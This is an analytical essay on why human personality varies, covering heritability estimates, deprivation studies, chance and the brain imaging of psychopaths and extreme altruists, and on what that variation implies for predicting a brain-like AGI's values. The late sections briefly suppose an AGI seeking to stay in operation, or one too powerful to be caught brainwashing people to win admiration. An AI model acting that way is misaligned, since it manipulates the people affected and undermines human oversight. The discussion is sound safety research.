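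The method also assumes that people choose partners without regard to the trait. If tall people tend to marry tall people, their fraternal twins share more than half of the genes that affect height. Suppose that genes explain half of the variation in a trait, the home has no effect, and fraternal twins share 60 per cent of the relevant genes. The correlation will be 0.50 for identical twins and 0.30 for fraternal twins, and the method will wrongly attribute 40 per cent of the variation to genes and 10 per cent to the home.

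Finally, the equations assume that the effects of genes add up, but the effect of one gene variant sometimes depends on another. Fraternal twins share about half of their varying genes but only about a quarter of the pairs, so they are much less alike than identical twins in traits that depend on pairs. If such pairs account for 40 per cent of the variation in a trait and the home for 10 per cent, identical twins will correlate at 0.50 and fraternal twins at 0.20. The equations then give a genetic share of 60 per cent and a shared environment of −10 per cent, which hides the real effect of upbringing.

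Byrnes thinks that combinations of inherited tendencies matter a great deal for personality. He suspects that doctors diagnose antisocial personality disorder in two quite different groups, people with anger problems and people whose bodies are under-aroused. Similarly, one person may seek company because they want love and another because they want others to fear them. If he is right, the effect of any one inherited tendency depends on the rest of the person. Editing an AGI's drives one at a time would then look less promising, since turning down anger might help one design and do little for another.

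### Genomes give lower numbers

Researchers can now check twin estimates against DNA. In *Estimation and mapping of the missing heritability of human phenotypes*, Wainschtein, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analysed the whole genomes of 347,630 unrelated people of European ancestry in the UK Biobank, a large British health database. In effect, they tested whether people who share slightly more of 40 million genetic variants are also more alike in their traits. Average heritability across 34 traits was 28 per cent, ranging from 7.5 per cent for number of children to 71 per cent for height. Neuroticism, the tendency to worry and feel bad, was 18.5 per cent heritable. It was the only standard personality score among the traits, which were mostly bodily measurements and diseases and included no measure of callousness or altruism.

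These figures are about 88 per cent of the team's estimates from relatives in the same database, so sequencing captures most of the heritability that ordinary family comparisons suggest. But the figures are far below the usual twin estimates of 50 to 60 per cent.

The geneticist Sasha Gusev argues that the twin estimates are too high. His *The missing heritability question is now (mostly) answered* adds evidence from two methods that work within families. One relies on the fact that siblings share half of their varying genes only on average. Some pairs share slightly more than others by chance, so researchers can test whether pairs who share more are also more alike. The other uses the parents' genomes to isolate the random part of what each child inherited. Averaged across traits, both methods and the UK Biobank analysis give a heritability of about 30 per cent, though they used different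 people and mostly different traits.

Byrnes, writing before the UK Biobank results came out, rejected the idea that twin studies are badly wrong. He explains the gap for personality by the combinations of genes just described, which can make identical twins very alike without showing up in the summed effects of single variants. These combinations would also be almost impossible to find one by one. If a thousand variants affect thrill-seeking and another thousand affect bone fragility, the number of sports injuries someone suffers could depend on a million tiny interactions.

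Gusev answers that the sibling method should pick up many such interactions, yet its estimates still average 30 per cent. This is a strong answer for the traits that researchers have tested, but those are mostly physical, and Byrnes doesn't expect interactions to matter much for height or blood pressure. For body mass index, which depends partly on behaviour, the sibling method gave estimates of 39 to 55 per cent, while the other methods gave 29 to 34 per cent. Gusev takes this as a sign of interactions there.

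Personality research shows the same gap. *Heritability of personality*, a meta-analysis, found an average heritability of 47 per cent in twin studies and 22 per cent in family and adoption studies. The cause is unsettled, since the gap could come from inflated twin estimates or from the effects of combinations of genes, which identical twins share completely and parents rarely pass on intact.

Others object to dividing the differences between genes and surroundings at all. Moore and Shenk (2016) argue in *The heritability fallacy* that heritability does not measure how far genes or surroundings cause a trait, and that the term does more harm than good. Turkheimer, in *Missing Heritability Revisited*, warns against treating the heritability of a trait such as intelligence as a fixed biological quantity that better tools will eventually measure precisely. An old thought experiment supports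 them. Suppose a society despises red-haired children, so parents neglect them and schools exclude them. Genes for red hair would then be correlated with low test scores. Those scores would be heritable, but they would rise if people stopped mistreating the children.

Given this dispute, the genetic share of personality could be anywhere from about a fifth to a half. A lower share would not by itself mean that parents matter more, because some of the evidence that ordinary homes matter little comes from adoption studies, which don't rely on the twin equations. If homes strongly shaped adult personality, unrelated children raised together would resemble each other as adults, but on most measures they hardly do.

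### Why ordinary homes matter so little, and when homes matter a lot

Byrnes attributes the weak effect of parents to the way children help shape their own development. Children choose whom to admire, usually somewhat older children more than adults, and then adopt those people's values. In machine learning terms, he thinks of parents as people in the child's training environment rather than as the trainers.

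He also separates obvious ways of living from obscure ones. By adulthood a person has had some 200,000 hours of experience, and will have tried being dishonest, vain or hostile and found out whether it suits them. Upbringing makes little difference to these traits because everyone tries them anyway. But a child may never come across needlework, or a particular small town in Indiana, unless someone introduces them to it. Parents who do so make the child much more likely to choose it later.

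In research that Byrnes reviews, the shared environment strongly affects which religion people belong to and which party they support, but has little effect on whether their general outlook is liberal or conservative. Someone may join the local party by default and then find a place within it that suits their temperament. This helps explain why countries in the World Values Survey differ more over religion and sexuality than over altruism.

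A twin or adoption study can only detect the effects of things that vary among the families in it. If nearly every child in the sample eats enough and has somebody who talks to them, the study cannot measure the effects of going without food or conversation. Adoption agencies also choose adoptive parents carefully, which further narrows the range of families.

When Romania's communist government fell in 1989, many thousands of children were living in institutions where babies spent most of the day in cots, with little food, talk or touch. The English and Romanian Adoptees study followed 165 children, most of them from these institutions, whom British families adopted before the age of three and a half. Those who had spent less than six months in an institution developed much like children adopted within Britain. Those who had stayed longer were more likely, even as young adults, to have trouble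 paying attention, show features resembling autism and be indiscriminately friendly with strangers. About a fifth of the children who had stayed longer had none of these problems at any age.

Adoption was not random, so children who left early may have differed from the start. The Bucharest Early Intervention Project avoided this problem by randomly assigning 136 institutionalised children to foster families or the usual care. At age 12, boys in the foster-care group showed fewer callous and unemotional traits than boys who received the usual care. Because the assignment was random, genes can't explain the difference. Growing up without a home may therefore affect how cold a child becomes, even if differences between ordinary homes have very little effect.

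Whole societies may have an influence too. In 2025 the psychologist Ingo Zettler and colleagues compared about 1.8 million people across 183 countries, and separately compared American states. They measured "dark" personality, meaning a general readiness to pursue one's own interests at other people's expense and to find excuses for it. People scored higher, on average, in places that had had more corruption, inequality, poverty and violence about twenty years earlier. The time lag is some evidence that these conditions came first, but it doesn't settle the question, because corrupt countries tend to stay corrupt and selfish people help to keep them so. The respondents were also volunteers who filled in an online questionnaire, so they may not represent their societies. And differences between the averages of places don't explain most of the differences between individuals.

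### Chance

Genes and the shared environment leave about half of the variation in personality unexplained. Byrnes lists several possible sources of this remainder, including survey noise. If people's scores on a repeated test correlated at 0.80, noise would make up 20 points of the 53 per cent in the table. The other 33 points would be about two fifths of the variation that isn't noise.

Another component is luck in life, as when one twin happens to make a friend who leads them to a good job and a spouse. Chance also affects biology. One study found that an average pair of identical twins differs by about 360 new mutations, and far more random events than that occur as a brain grows.

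Researchers had hoped to find systematic causes of this remainder, such as favouritism by parents or teachers. When they measured such differences in siblings' experiences, none had an effect they could distinguish from zero. Turkheimer called this the "gloomy prospect", because it suggests that the remainder consists of countless small events with no pattern.

In animal studies, researchers can hold genes and surroundings nearly constant and see what differences remain. In a 2013 study, Julia Freund and colleagues put 40 genetically identical mice in one large, multi-level enclosure with plenty to explore and tracked their positions for three months. Over time the mice became more different in how they roamed, with some visiting the whole enclosure and others keeping to a few places. Those that roamed more widely tended to grow more new neurons in the hippocampus, a brain region that helps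 with memory and navigation.

The mice lived in the same enclosure but had different experiences there. A mouse that met an aggressive neighbour on its first day might have stayed in a corner from then on. In 2017, David Bierbach and colleagues prevented such encounters in a study of the Amazon molly, a small fish whose all-female populations reproduce by cloning. They separated the fish at birth and kept each alone in a tank set up like the others. The fish still developed consistent individual differences in behaviour. Fish allowed more company early in life varied no more than the solitary ones, which suggests that social contact did not cause the differences. Members of the team later filmed cloned mollies from birth and saw differences in activity on the first day that widened over the next ten weeks.

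We can't learn anything about kindness from how active a fish is, and tanks that look the same to a scientist can differ in ways that affect the fish. Eggs from one mother may hold different amounts of yolk. Still, the experiments make it unlikely that copying genes and standardising the surroundings would be enough to make human personalities alike.

### The same causes in a machine

Each of the three causes has a rough counterpart in a brain-like AGI, and developers would control some of them better than others.

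| In people | In an engineered system | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Genes | Source code: the reward function, the learning rules, the size and layout of the network | Developers write it and can repeat it exactly |
| Shared and personal experience | Training experience, followed by everything the system learns in use | Developers choose the early part and lose control of the rest |
| Accidents of development | Random initial conditions, such as the starting strengths of the connections, and other randomness during learning | Developers can fix or vary the random numbers, though not the accidents of the outside world |

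The human percentages don't apply to this table. If a company ran a thousand systems from one set of source code, the heritability of their values would be zero, because their code would not vary. Experience and chance would explain all the variation in their values, however important the code was.

Code could also matter much more for machines than genes do for people. Human genomes are all variations on one design, and practically all of them produce a brainstem that makes pain unpleasant and a hypothalamus that drives people to eat. Two programmers, however, can write reward functions with nothing in common. A genetic share of 20 or 50 per cent therefore measures the effect of small variations within the human design, not the effect of using a different design.

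Which ordinary home a child grows up in makes little lasting difference, partly because ordinary homes already give children most of what a developing mind needs, including food, language, play and people who react to them. An AGI that learned from simulations and text could have an early life even less like family life than life in a Romanian orphanage was, so studies of deprivation may be a better guide than studies of middle-class adoption. This is one reason to consider raising an AGI in a human family.

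Of the three factors, chance is the easiest to study in machines. If Byrnes is right that the Learning Subsystem begins with something like random weights, two AGIs with the same code and the same lessons could start from different weights and form different wants. Developers could repeat a training run with the same random numbers and, if they controlled every other detail, get the same result. They could also change only those numbers and measure how much the results vary. A child's upbringing can't be repeated this way. Exact repeats also become impossible for an AGI once it starts talking to people, because they won't say the same things at the same moments the second time.

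Genes, upbringing and chance also influence one another. A mouse that explores more comes across more things to explore. An AGI with a copy of Approval Reward could drift toward generosity or bullying depending on whom it happened to admire first.

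## What differs in the brains of very callous and very kind people?

A modest difference in what people's brains find rewarding can produce a large difference in behavior, because many choices depend on which of two options feels slightly better. Suppose that visiting a friend in hospital involves 4 units of effort and boredom, while seeing the friend cheer up brings 5 units of pleasure through Sympathy Reward, the drive that makes a friend's happiness pleasant. The person therefore goes. Someone whose Sympathy Reward is 30 per cent weaker gets only 3.5 units of pleasure from the same visit, so they stay at home every time they face such a choice. On Byrnes's account, the gap between them should then widen, because only the first person learns to associate hospital visits with something pleasant.

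These numbers are invented, because nobody has directly measured the strength of a human social drive. Researchers have scanned the brains of very callous and very kind people, mostly prisoners who score high for psychopathy and people who have given a kidney to a stranger. Much of this work concerns the amygdala, a small structure deep in each side of the brain that responds to threats and to other people's expressions, especially fearful ones.

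### The amygdala in psychopathic people

In prisons, researchers usually measure psychopathy with the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised. It has 20 items, and a common cut-off for psychopathy is 30 points out of 40. Some items describe coldness, such as shallow emotions, manipulation and lack of guilt. Others describe conduct, such as impulsiveness, crime and a constant need for stimulation. The two clusters are only loosely correlated, so one prisoner may be mainly cold and another mainly reckless.

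For many years the leading theory was that psychopathic people have an underactive amygdala. The idea was that a child who is barely affected by frightened faces may never learn that frightening people is bad. Consistent with this theory, several studies found weaker amygdala responses in psychopathic people when they were learning to expect something unpleasant, looking at emotional faces or judging moral questions.

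However, many of these researchers had looked only at regions they already suspected. Deming and Koenigs (2020), in *Functional neural correlates of psychopathy*, counted 68 brain-imaging studies of psychopathy that tested regions chosen in advance and 50 that searched the whole brain. They then pooled 25 whole-brain studies of people doing various tasks. Higher psychopathy was associated with more activity in the right amygdala. They found no sign of the expected reduction, even in a preliminary analysis of tasks involving emotional faces.

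Other meta-analyses have reached the opposite result. *Exploring the neural correlates of (altered) moral cognition in psychopaths* reports reduced activity in the right amygdala, as does an earlier meta-analysis that Deming and Koenigs set out to improve on. Deming and Koenigs replicated none of that earlier meta-analysis's findings. They blame its method, which let a few studies that reported many points of activity dominate the result. But their own method excluded every study that examined only brain regions chosen in advance, and much of the evidence for an underactive amygdala comes from those studies.

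The evidence on the amygdala's size is also unsettled. In *Is the Psychopathic Brain an Artifact of Coding Bias?*, Jalava, Griffiths and colleagues (2021) collected 38 studies of brain structure that used the checklist or its short version. Of the 13 amygdala results in these studies, six showed no difference, four showed a smaller amygdala, one showed a larger one, and two concerned its shape or a more complicated relation between size and score. Review articles made the abnormality look far more certain than it was. They mentioned amygdala findings 116 times, and only three of those findings showed no difference. Across all brain regions, 64 per cent of the original results showed no difference, compared with 9 per cent of the results reported in the reviews.

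Deming and Koenigs did find one reduction in activity that they had predicted, in the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, a region involved in pain, unpleasant feelings and the control of attention. They also found more activity in parts of the default mode network, a set of regions that are active when people think about themselves and usually quieten when a task demands attention to the outside world. Psychopathic people may therefore keep attending to their own concerns when others would stop. Deming and Koenigs call part of this explanation speculative, and their data can't show whether the network's activity rose above its usual level or just failed to drop.

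### People who give a kidney to a stranger

By 2015, fewer than 2,000 people in the United States had given a kidney to a stranger. Abigail Marsh, a psychologist at Georgetown University, suspected that these donors' brains would differ from the average in the opposite direction to psychopaths' brains. She and her colleagues tested this in *Neural and cognitive characteristics of extraordinary altruists* (2014). Discover's *Seat of selflessness found in brains of extreme altruists* reports that they compared 19 donors with 20 other adults and found that the donors' right amygdala was 8 per cent larger. It was also more active when the donors saw fearful faces, and they were better at recognising fear, according to Georgetown University Medical Center's *Brain Structure of Kidney Donors May Make Them More Altruistic*. A review, *Psychopathy to Altruism*, adds that the size difference remained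 after the team allowed for the donors' larger brains, and that donors responded less than other people to angry faces.

Marsh and her colleagues concluded that people lie along a continuum of caring, with psychopaths at one end and such donors at the other. But their study had only about 20 people in each group, which gives a four in five chance of detecting a difference of roughly 0.9 standard deviations. A study of this size will usually detect a smaller difference only when chance has exaggerated it, so 8 per cent may well be too high. Later studies of altruism and the amygdala have had mixed results, according to *The neurophysiological correlates of altruism*, a review of brain and body measurements. O’Connell, Brethel-Haurwitz and colleagues (2019), in *Increased similarity of neural responses to experienced and empathic distress in costly altruism*, found that kidney donors' brains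 differed in another way, responding more similarly to their own distress and to someone else's than other people's brains did. The claim that donors are the reverse of psychopaths also depends on the finding that psychopaths have a small, underactive amygdala, which is now in doubt.

The evidence from questionnaires and choices covers many more people. In *Unselfish traits and social decision-making patterns characterize six populations of real-world extraordinary altruists* (2023), Rhoads, Vekaria and colleagues compared 347 altruists with 207 controls. The altruists had donated a kidney, part of a liver or bone marrow, won a medal for risking their lives to save someone, or done humanitarian work for organisations such as Doctors Without Borders. Five of the six groups scored higher than the controls on honesty-humility, a personality trait that covers unwillingness to exploit others for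 gain. The exception was the liver donors, of whom there were only 12. Self-reported empathy did not reliably separate the altruists from the controls.

Of these participants, 275 also did a test of how much they would give up for others. Each imagined a list of the 100 people closest to them, from a best friend or relative at number 1 to a near-stranger at number 100, and chose between keeping money and giving some up for a particular person. A simple formula describes the choices:

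*v* = *V*₀ / (1 + *kN*)

Here *v* is the amount someone will give up for person number *N*, *V*₀ is roughly what they will give up for the closest people, and *k* sets how fast their generosity falls with distance. People who had given a kidney to a stranger had an estimated *k* about a quarter of the controls'. If *V*₀ is 85 dollars, an ordinary person with a *k* of 0.06 will give up about 80 dollars for person number 1 and 12 dollars for number 100. Someone with a *k* of 0.015 will give up about 84 and 34 dollars. The two people treat their best friends almost identically, but the second gives nearly three times as much to a near-stranger.

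This is the best support for the idea that very kind people have the same system as everyone else with one setting changed. But the heroic rescuers and the marrow donors did not differ clearly from the controls in *k*, and the altruists all took the test after their good deed, which might have changed how they thought of themselves. Altruists also overlap with other people. When Rhoads and colleagues trained a classifier on 25 measures, it ranked a random altruist above a random control about three times in four.

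Surveys of general values, like Schwartz's, can fail to distinguish very kind people from others. Amormino, Ploe and Marsh (2022), in *Moral foundations, values, and judgments in extraordinary altruists*, compared 61 people who had donated a kidney to a stranger with 58 controls and found no difference in their basic values. But the donors cared more about harm and agreed more strongly that one should help everybody impartially.

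### A broken mechanism or a different reward?

In a 2018 experiment, Lindsey Drayton and colleagues showed 106 male prisoners pictures of a room with dots on its walls and a cartoon figure who could not always see all of them. Most people take longer to say how many dots they themselves see when the figure sees a different number, because they automatically take in the figure's view. Prisoners with higher psychopathy scores slowed down less. But when they had to say how many dots the figure saw, their own view distracted them as much as it did the other prisoners.

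On the deficit reading, the mechanism that makes most people notice other minds automatically is broken in psychopaths. They can still work out what someone thinks or feels, but they do it deliberately, when it is useful to them. Hurting a person is easier if you can choose not to think about their pain. This reading explains why psychopaths often do well on untimed tests of understanding others, which leave time for deliberate effort.

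Byrnes tentatively suggests that callous people differ in what they find rewarding. Most children often enjoy thinking about other people's feelings, so they do it thousands of times until it becomes automatic. If a child gets little pleasure from it, perhaps because Sympathy Reward is weak, the habit never forms. Byrnes argues that this doesn't require a brain malfunction, just as nobody would infer one from his dislike of scary films. He thinks of everyone as having the same dials, with some people's set to unusual positions.

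Byrnes reads a 2004 experiment by James Blair and colleagues in the same way. Psychopathic men played a computer game in which responding to some items won points and responding to others lost them, and they kept responding to more of the losing items than other men did. Byrnes suggests that they may have minded losing points less, or given up some points to have more fun, rather than had trouble learning from punishment. He strongly suspects that a low aversion to losses would give psychopaths the advantage in other games.

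Asking people to empathise helps to test the two readings. In 2013, Harma Meffert and colleagues scanned psychopathic offenders and other men as they watched films of hands caressing, hurting or pushing away one another. The psychopathic offenders' brains responded less than the other men's when everyone simply watched, but the gap shrank considerably when the researchers asked them all to feel what the people in the films felt.

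This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that psychopaths are unable to share feelings, but they could still have a narrower deficit, in which an automatic mechanism is broken while deliberate empathy works. Researchers could test this by rewarding psychopathic people for attending to others' feelings over many months and then repeating the dot test. Practice should make the attention automatic if they lack only the habit, but it should stay effortful if the mechanism is broken. Researchers could also follow young children to see which difference appears first. If Byrnes is right, some children should take less pleasure in other people's happiness before they begin to notice it less.

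Byrnes also predicts that a psychopath raised in the community of B. F. Skinner's novel *Walden Two*, which relies on rewarding good behaviour instead of punishing bad behaviour, would still be a psychopath. If psychopaths' only problem were a failure to learn from punishment, such an upbringing should help a great deal.

Some evidence on reward favours his reading. Deming and Koenigs cite studies in which psychopathic people had a larger striatum, a region central to reward and motivation, and more activity in part of it when they expected a reward. But Deming and Koenigs also predicted more striatal activity across the 25 studies they pooled, and did not find it. This was a weak test, because most of those studies used tasks involving faces, moral judgements and the like rather than rewards.

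Better evidence comes from ordinary people. Molly Crockett and colleagues let volunteers earn money by allowing electric shocks either to themselves or to somebody else, and many demanded more money to shock the other person. *Modeling Morality in 3‐D*, a review, reports that in the more reluctant volunteers, the striatum responded less to money earned by hurting somebody else than to money earned by hurting themselves. The strength of their reluctance was not related to how strongly their brains responded to the other person's pain. Perhaps decent people refuse such money partly because they find it less rewarding.

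Attempts to link psychopathy to how individual brains respond to reward and punishment have been less successful. *A four-factor model of psychopathy assessed via neural reinforcement sensitivity theory* repeated an earlier study in a new sample. Bolder people again reported less fear and anxiety and more pursuit of rewards in questionnaires, but the small links with brain measurements found in the earlier study did not replicate.

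These findings don't show that the difference is inborn. Byrnes counts the amygdala and striatum as part of the Learning Subsystem, so either could respond unusually because of what a person has learned. The studies described here provide little evidence about the hypothalamus and brainstem, which are thought to contain the innate drives but are small, deep and hard to scan.

### When another person's pain is the reward

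Indifference does not explain sadism, because a sadist has to notice another person's pain and care about it. A callous thief who pushes an old woman out of his way would be just as happy if she stepped aside, but a sadist would be disappointed.

This fits Byrnes's idea of Schadenfreude Reward, which makes an enemy's suffering pleasant. Ordinary people seem to have some of it. In a 2006 experiment, Tania Singer and colleagues had 32 volunteers play a money game with two actors, one who played fairly and one who played unfairly, then scanned the volunteers' brains while the actors received painful shocks. When the fair player was in pain, both men and women showed activity in regions that respond to one's own pain. When the unfair player was in pain, the men showed much less activity in those regions and more in reward regions. The reward activity was greatest in the men who most wanted revenge.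 The women's responses changed much less.

Sadists enjoy the suffering of people who have done nothing to them. In a 2013 study, Erin Buckels and colleagues asked 71 students to choose between killing woodlice in a modified coffee grinder, helping someone else kill them, cleaning dirty toilets and putting a hand in ice water. A hidden barrier kept the woodlice safe. A little over a quarter of the students chose to do the killing. They tended to score higher on a questionnaire about enjoying cruelty, and among high scorers, those who chose killing reported more pleasure than those who picked another task.

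Brain evidence on serious sadism is scarce. In 2012, Carla Harenski and colleagues showed pictures of people in pain to 15 violent sexual offenders, eight of them sadists. The sadists' left amygdala responded more strongly than the other offenders' did, and they rated the pain as more severe. Both results fit the idea that sadists pay close attention to suffering. But eight sadists are too few to support a firm conclusion, and the study does not show whether an inborn drive or years of fantasy produced the response.

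Schadenfreude Reward could lead to sadism in two ways. A person with an ordinary drive could come to see nearly everybody as an enemy, or the drive itself could apply to strangers as well as enemies. Byrnes also suspects that some psychopaths are cruel because they are perpetually bored and find other people's reactions exciting. They might be satisfied by another source of excitement, such as a fast motorbike, but a sadist would not.

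Sadism is also hard to fit on a single continuum from callous to caring. On a sympathy scale that starts at zero, psychopathic coldness would be near zero and sadism below it. And one person can have strong positive feelings about his own children and strong negative ones about the prisoners he guards, so the sum of the two would be a poor guide to how he treats either.

### Why competence does not bring kindness

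Byrnes observes that neurotypical, autistic and sociopathic people differ hugely in the strength of their social drives, yet people in all three groups can be clever and achieve difficult goals. Two autistic people told him that learning to deal with others had felt like learning how a car engine works. He found that both understood other people very well.

In 2010, Alice Jones and colleagues compared boys with psychopathic tendencies, autistic boys and other boys, all aged 9 to 16. The boys with psychopathic tendencies understood what others were thinking but said they cared less when others got hurt. The autistic boys had more trouble working out what others were thinking, but their concern for victims was similar to that of other boys. It seems that how much people care about others can vary separately from how easily they understand them.

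Anyone who wants something from other people has a reason to predict them, which requires knowing how they feel. A capable learner is therefore likely to pick up this knowledge whatever its goals. Feeling the same way oneself adds little to the prediction. A salesman can know that a customer is lonely, and use that to make a sale, without feeling sad himself.

In 2013, Ernest O'Boyle and colleagues pooled studies of psychopathy and general mental ability and found almost no correlation. There are few good studies of highly successful psychopaths, and the impulsive side of psychopathy does ruin many lives. But the coldness doesn't seem to require low mental ability, and high ability does not prevent it. The human evidence therefore doesn't support the hope that a machine will become kind simply by becoming more intelligent.

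### Where the settings run out

The same trait can sometimes lead to opposite conduct. The psychologist David Lykken argued that fearless children are hard to raise because punishment hardly worries them. He thought that some grow up to be criminals, while others learn good conduct through pride and become heroes. *Psychopathy and Pride*, which tested his ideas, reports that in several samples of students and other adults, people who had done more antisocial things had also done more heroic ones. If people varied only on a single scale from selfish to selfless, those who had done more antisocial things should have done fewer heroic ones. Fearlessness may help someone run into a burning house, but a kidney donor has months to think and may be frightened throughout.

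Who counts as a friend also depends heavily on experience. Byrnes describes someone who thinks of bees as little machines, then comes to care about them after reading a blog post or after people they admire start to care about bees. Their Sympathy Reward is no stronger than before, but it now applies to bees. Experience can also narrow sympathy. People shut out a sufferer partly because ignoring them feels better than sharing their distress, and a culture that supplies excuses makes that easier.

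Sudden changes in whole populations are the clearest evidence that learning and circumstance affect how people treat others. In Rwanda in 1994, many men with no history of violence took part in killing their Tutsi neighbours within weeks. Their genes had not changed, and it is hard to see how their innate drives could have. But officials, radio stations and armed gangs were now telling them to treat Tutsi as enemies, and refusing could be dangerous. Some people in the same villages hid their neighbours instead. Differences in drives may explain part of that, but so may religion, family ties, luck and having somewhere to hide them.

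## Does a humanlike design make an AGI's values predictable?

We could infer something about an AGI's values from its humanlike design, but much less about the values of one particular AGI than the word "humanlike" suggests. Writers on AI safety have linked humanlike design to predictability in several ways, and variation among humans is a far bigger problem for some of these links than for others.

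### Inheriting one person's motives

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) considers how to predict what an AI far cleverer than people would want. He defends the orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal pursued for its own sake. On this view, an extremely clever machine could devote itself to counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. In *AGI Safety Literature Review*, Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) conclude that developers who want an AGI to have good goals must design it to have them.

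Bostrom still thinks prediction is possible. If skilled designers succeed in giving a machine a particular goal, we can expect it to pursue that goal. Whatever its goal, we can expect it to seek things that help with most goals, such as staying in operation. If engineers create it directly from a human template, as in an accurate whole brain emulation, it may inherit the motives of the person copied. Bostrom calls this "predictability through inheritance", and warns that the copying process or later enhancement could easily corrupt those motives.

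Inheritance avoids the problem of human variety by starting from a particular person whose character others already know. A brain-like AGI would have no such person as a template, only the principles common to all human brains.

### Familiar drives

In 2017 David Jilk, Seth Herd, Stephen Read and Randall O'Reilly applied the idea to designs with no template. Their paper, *Anthropomorphic reasoning about neuromorphic AGI safety*, is about machines that imitate the essential computations of human thought, which is close to what Byrnes means by brain-like AGI. Jilk and his colleagues argued that anthropomorphic reasoning, which means explaining a machine's behaviour as if the machine were a person, is appropriate and even crucial for such machines, although AI researchers usually warn against it.

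In their account, drives such as hunger and the wish for company come before concepts and language, and shape what a child later learns. They suspect that an AGI would need curiosity and some social drives to become intelligent at all. If so, the orthogonality thesis, which says that any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal, would not hold for a neuromorphic AGI. Developers could also choose drives whose effects they know from people, such as caring for others and cooperating. Developers could copy satiation too. People stop wanting food when they have eaten enough, and an AGI whose rewards faded in the same way would be less likely to pursue one thing without limit.

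*Neuromorphic AI*, an entry on the AI safety forum LessWrong, reports the opposite view, that such systems are less safe than both whole brain emulation and AI designed from scratch. An emulation would reproduce someone's values faithfully, and a clean new design might allow theoretical guarantees, but a neuromorphic system would offer neither. Jilk and his colleagues answer that no kind of AGI can have such guarantees, because nobody can compute all the consequences of an action in an unpredictable world. They therefore see being able to compare a neuromorphic system with people as an advantage that other designs lack.

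That is a fair reply to anyone who demands proof, but it doesn't show how much we could learn from the comparison. We could expect an AGI with a drive for company to seek company, but we couldn't predict from that drive alone how it would treat people. People with a strong need for company include both devoted friends and jealous husbands who forbid their wives to go out.

One of the four co-authors no longer thinks the framing is adequate, even for a fairly human-like AGI, for two reasons. An AGI probably won't have human prosocial instincts, because they are very hard to reverse-engineer. Even if it had them, it would not share the society that is partly why people behave well. The co-author points to genocide and slavery, which neither psychopathy nor false beliefs alone can explain. Psychopathic people may help start such movements, but many ordinary people then persuade themselves that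 the victims deserve their treatment, because this protects their self-image and avoids conflict with their neighbours. Others don't believe it but go along because they fear for their families.

Better neuroscience could solve the problem of copying human instincts, but even with a perfect copy, an AGI's values would still depend on society. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues observe in *AI alignment is a human problem* that today's AI systems also operate without the social norms and institutions that constrain people. This could also help, because an AGI without neighbours could not be pressured into joining a massacre, although it also could not be shamed into behaving decently.

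In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes gives a pessimistic and an optimistic view of how far decency depends on other people. On the pessimistic view, he notes that when he is tempted to lie, he pictures being caught and feeling ashamed. An AGI powerful enough never to be caught would lose this restraint, and if it wanted admiration, it might find brainwashing people easier than earning it. On the optimistic view, pride does not need a real audience. Some people try to live up to how they would look to Jesus, or even to a cartoon character, and an AGI could not brainwash a cartoon character. He adds that Lee Kuan Yew held great power in Singapore for 30 years and stayed fairly sane and humble. Lee did, however, detain opponents without trial.

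Even if Byrnes is right about Lee, one example shows only that a person can stay decent while holding great power. To predict what a humanlike AGI would do with power, we would need to know how often people stay decent, and history has few cases of people with nearly unlimited power and none of people with an AGI's abilities.

### A sample from the human pool

Jacob Cannell, who writes about neuroscience and AI, expects AGI to be mostly humanlike even if no one copies the brain in detail. He thinks a general learning system trained on the record of human life will absorb human values, as children do. He also thinks most of what people want comes from one learning system, which pursues a mixture of altruism, curiosity and what researchers call empowerment.

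Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions affect what happens next. Its usual definition is the mutual information between the action *A* and the resulting state of the world *S*, which is

*I*(*A*; *S*) = *H*(*S*) − *H*(*S* | *A*),

where *H*(*S*) is the uncertainty about the state beforehand and *H*(*S* | *A*) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the action. Suppose that a child sets a lamp's switch at random to on or off. If the switch works, there is one bit of uncertainty about the lamp beforehand and none once we know what the child did, so the mutual information is one bit. If the switch does nothing, knowing the action doesn't help, and the mutual information is zero. An agent that seeks empowerment will prefer the switch that works. For Cannell, social status is much the same thing applied to people, because someone with high status can affect what others believe and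 do.

Cannell claims only that an AGI's values would mostly fall within the wide human range, not that they would match a typical person's. So although he defends humanlike AGI, he also describes its values as a draw from that range. His three ingredients also allow a lot of variety. A mind that wanted a lot of influence and cared a little about others could be a tyrant, while one with the proportions reversed could be a nurse, and both would have humanlike values.

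Byrnes discusses where he and Cannell agree and disagree in *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety*. His main reply to claims like Cannell's is that moral reasoning relies on social drives, which an AGI's builders may not include. Without those drives, a system could learn all about human ethics and be as unmoved by it as the callous people Byrnes has known. If he is right, an AGI's values would fall within the human range only if someone deliberately gave it the drives.

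### People as evidence about how values form

Alex Turner and Quintin Pope made a more modest claim in 2022. They argued that people are invaluable evidence about how an intelligent mind comes to value anything at all, and that researchers should work out how this happens. Saying that evolution favoured kindness isn't enough, because that explains why the mechanism exists but not how it works in a growing child. Turner and Pope didn't argue that an AGI would turn out like a person, but the same principles may apply to both, just as the principles that keep birds in the air also keep up cargo planes, which carry loads no bird could lift.

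Critics doubted that the mechanism would work in something much more powerful than a person. They argued that people have roughly similar power over one another and treat weaker creatures such as animals badly, and that someone who had always been able to destroy any opponent would probably not grow up kind. Defenders pointed out that parents have enormous power over small children and usually love them, and that some people care deeply about animals. To settle the question, we would need to know why the parents and animal lovers care, and whether the same cause would work in a far more powerful mind.

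Some defenders even see human variety as good news. Picking the kindest of 1,000 people takes about 10 bits of selection, because halving the group ten times leaves about one person. The defenders point out that engineers can apply far more selection than that when they train a machine. If people hardly differed, we would have reason to suspect that human kindness was already near its limit. But the variety shows only that there is room to move within the human range, and engineers would be moving beyond it.

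Byrnes defends an even weaker claim, that some people have ended up with basically the motives we would want an AGI to have. According to Byrnes, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is otherwise very pessimistic about AI, has said something similar and named two AI safety researchers, Carl Shulman and Paul Christiano, as examples. But the claim would be true even if only one person in a million had such motives, and then a randomly chosen person would almost certainly lack them.

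One critic of this claim suspects that our mental limits help shape our morals, so a design might be trustworthy at human level but not with ten times the resources. Byrnes answered that unusually inventive people don't seem to have worse motives than others, and asked whether the critic would expect their own motives to turn malign if they had more time to think and a better memory. He suspected that they mostly agreed, since the critic was saying that the approach might fail without more research and he was saying that it might succeed with more.

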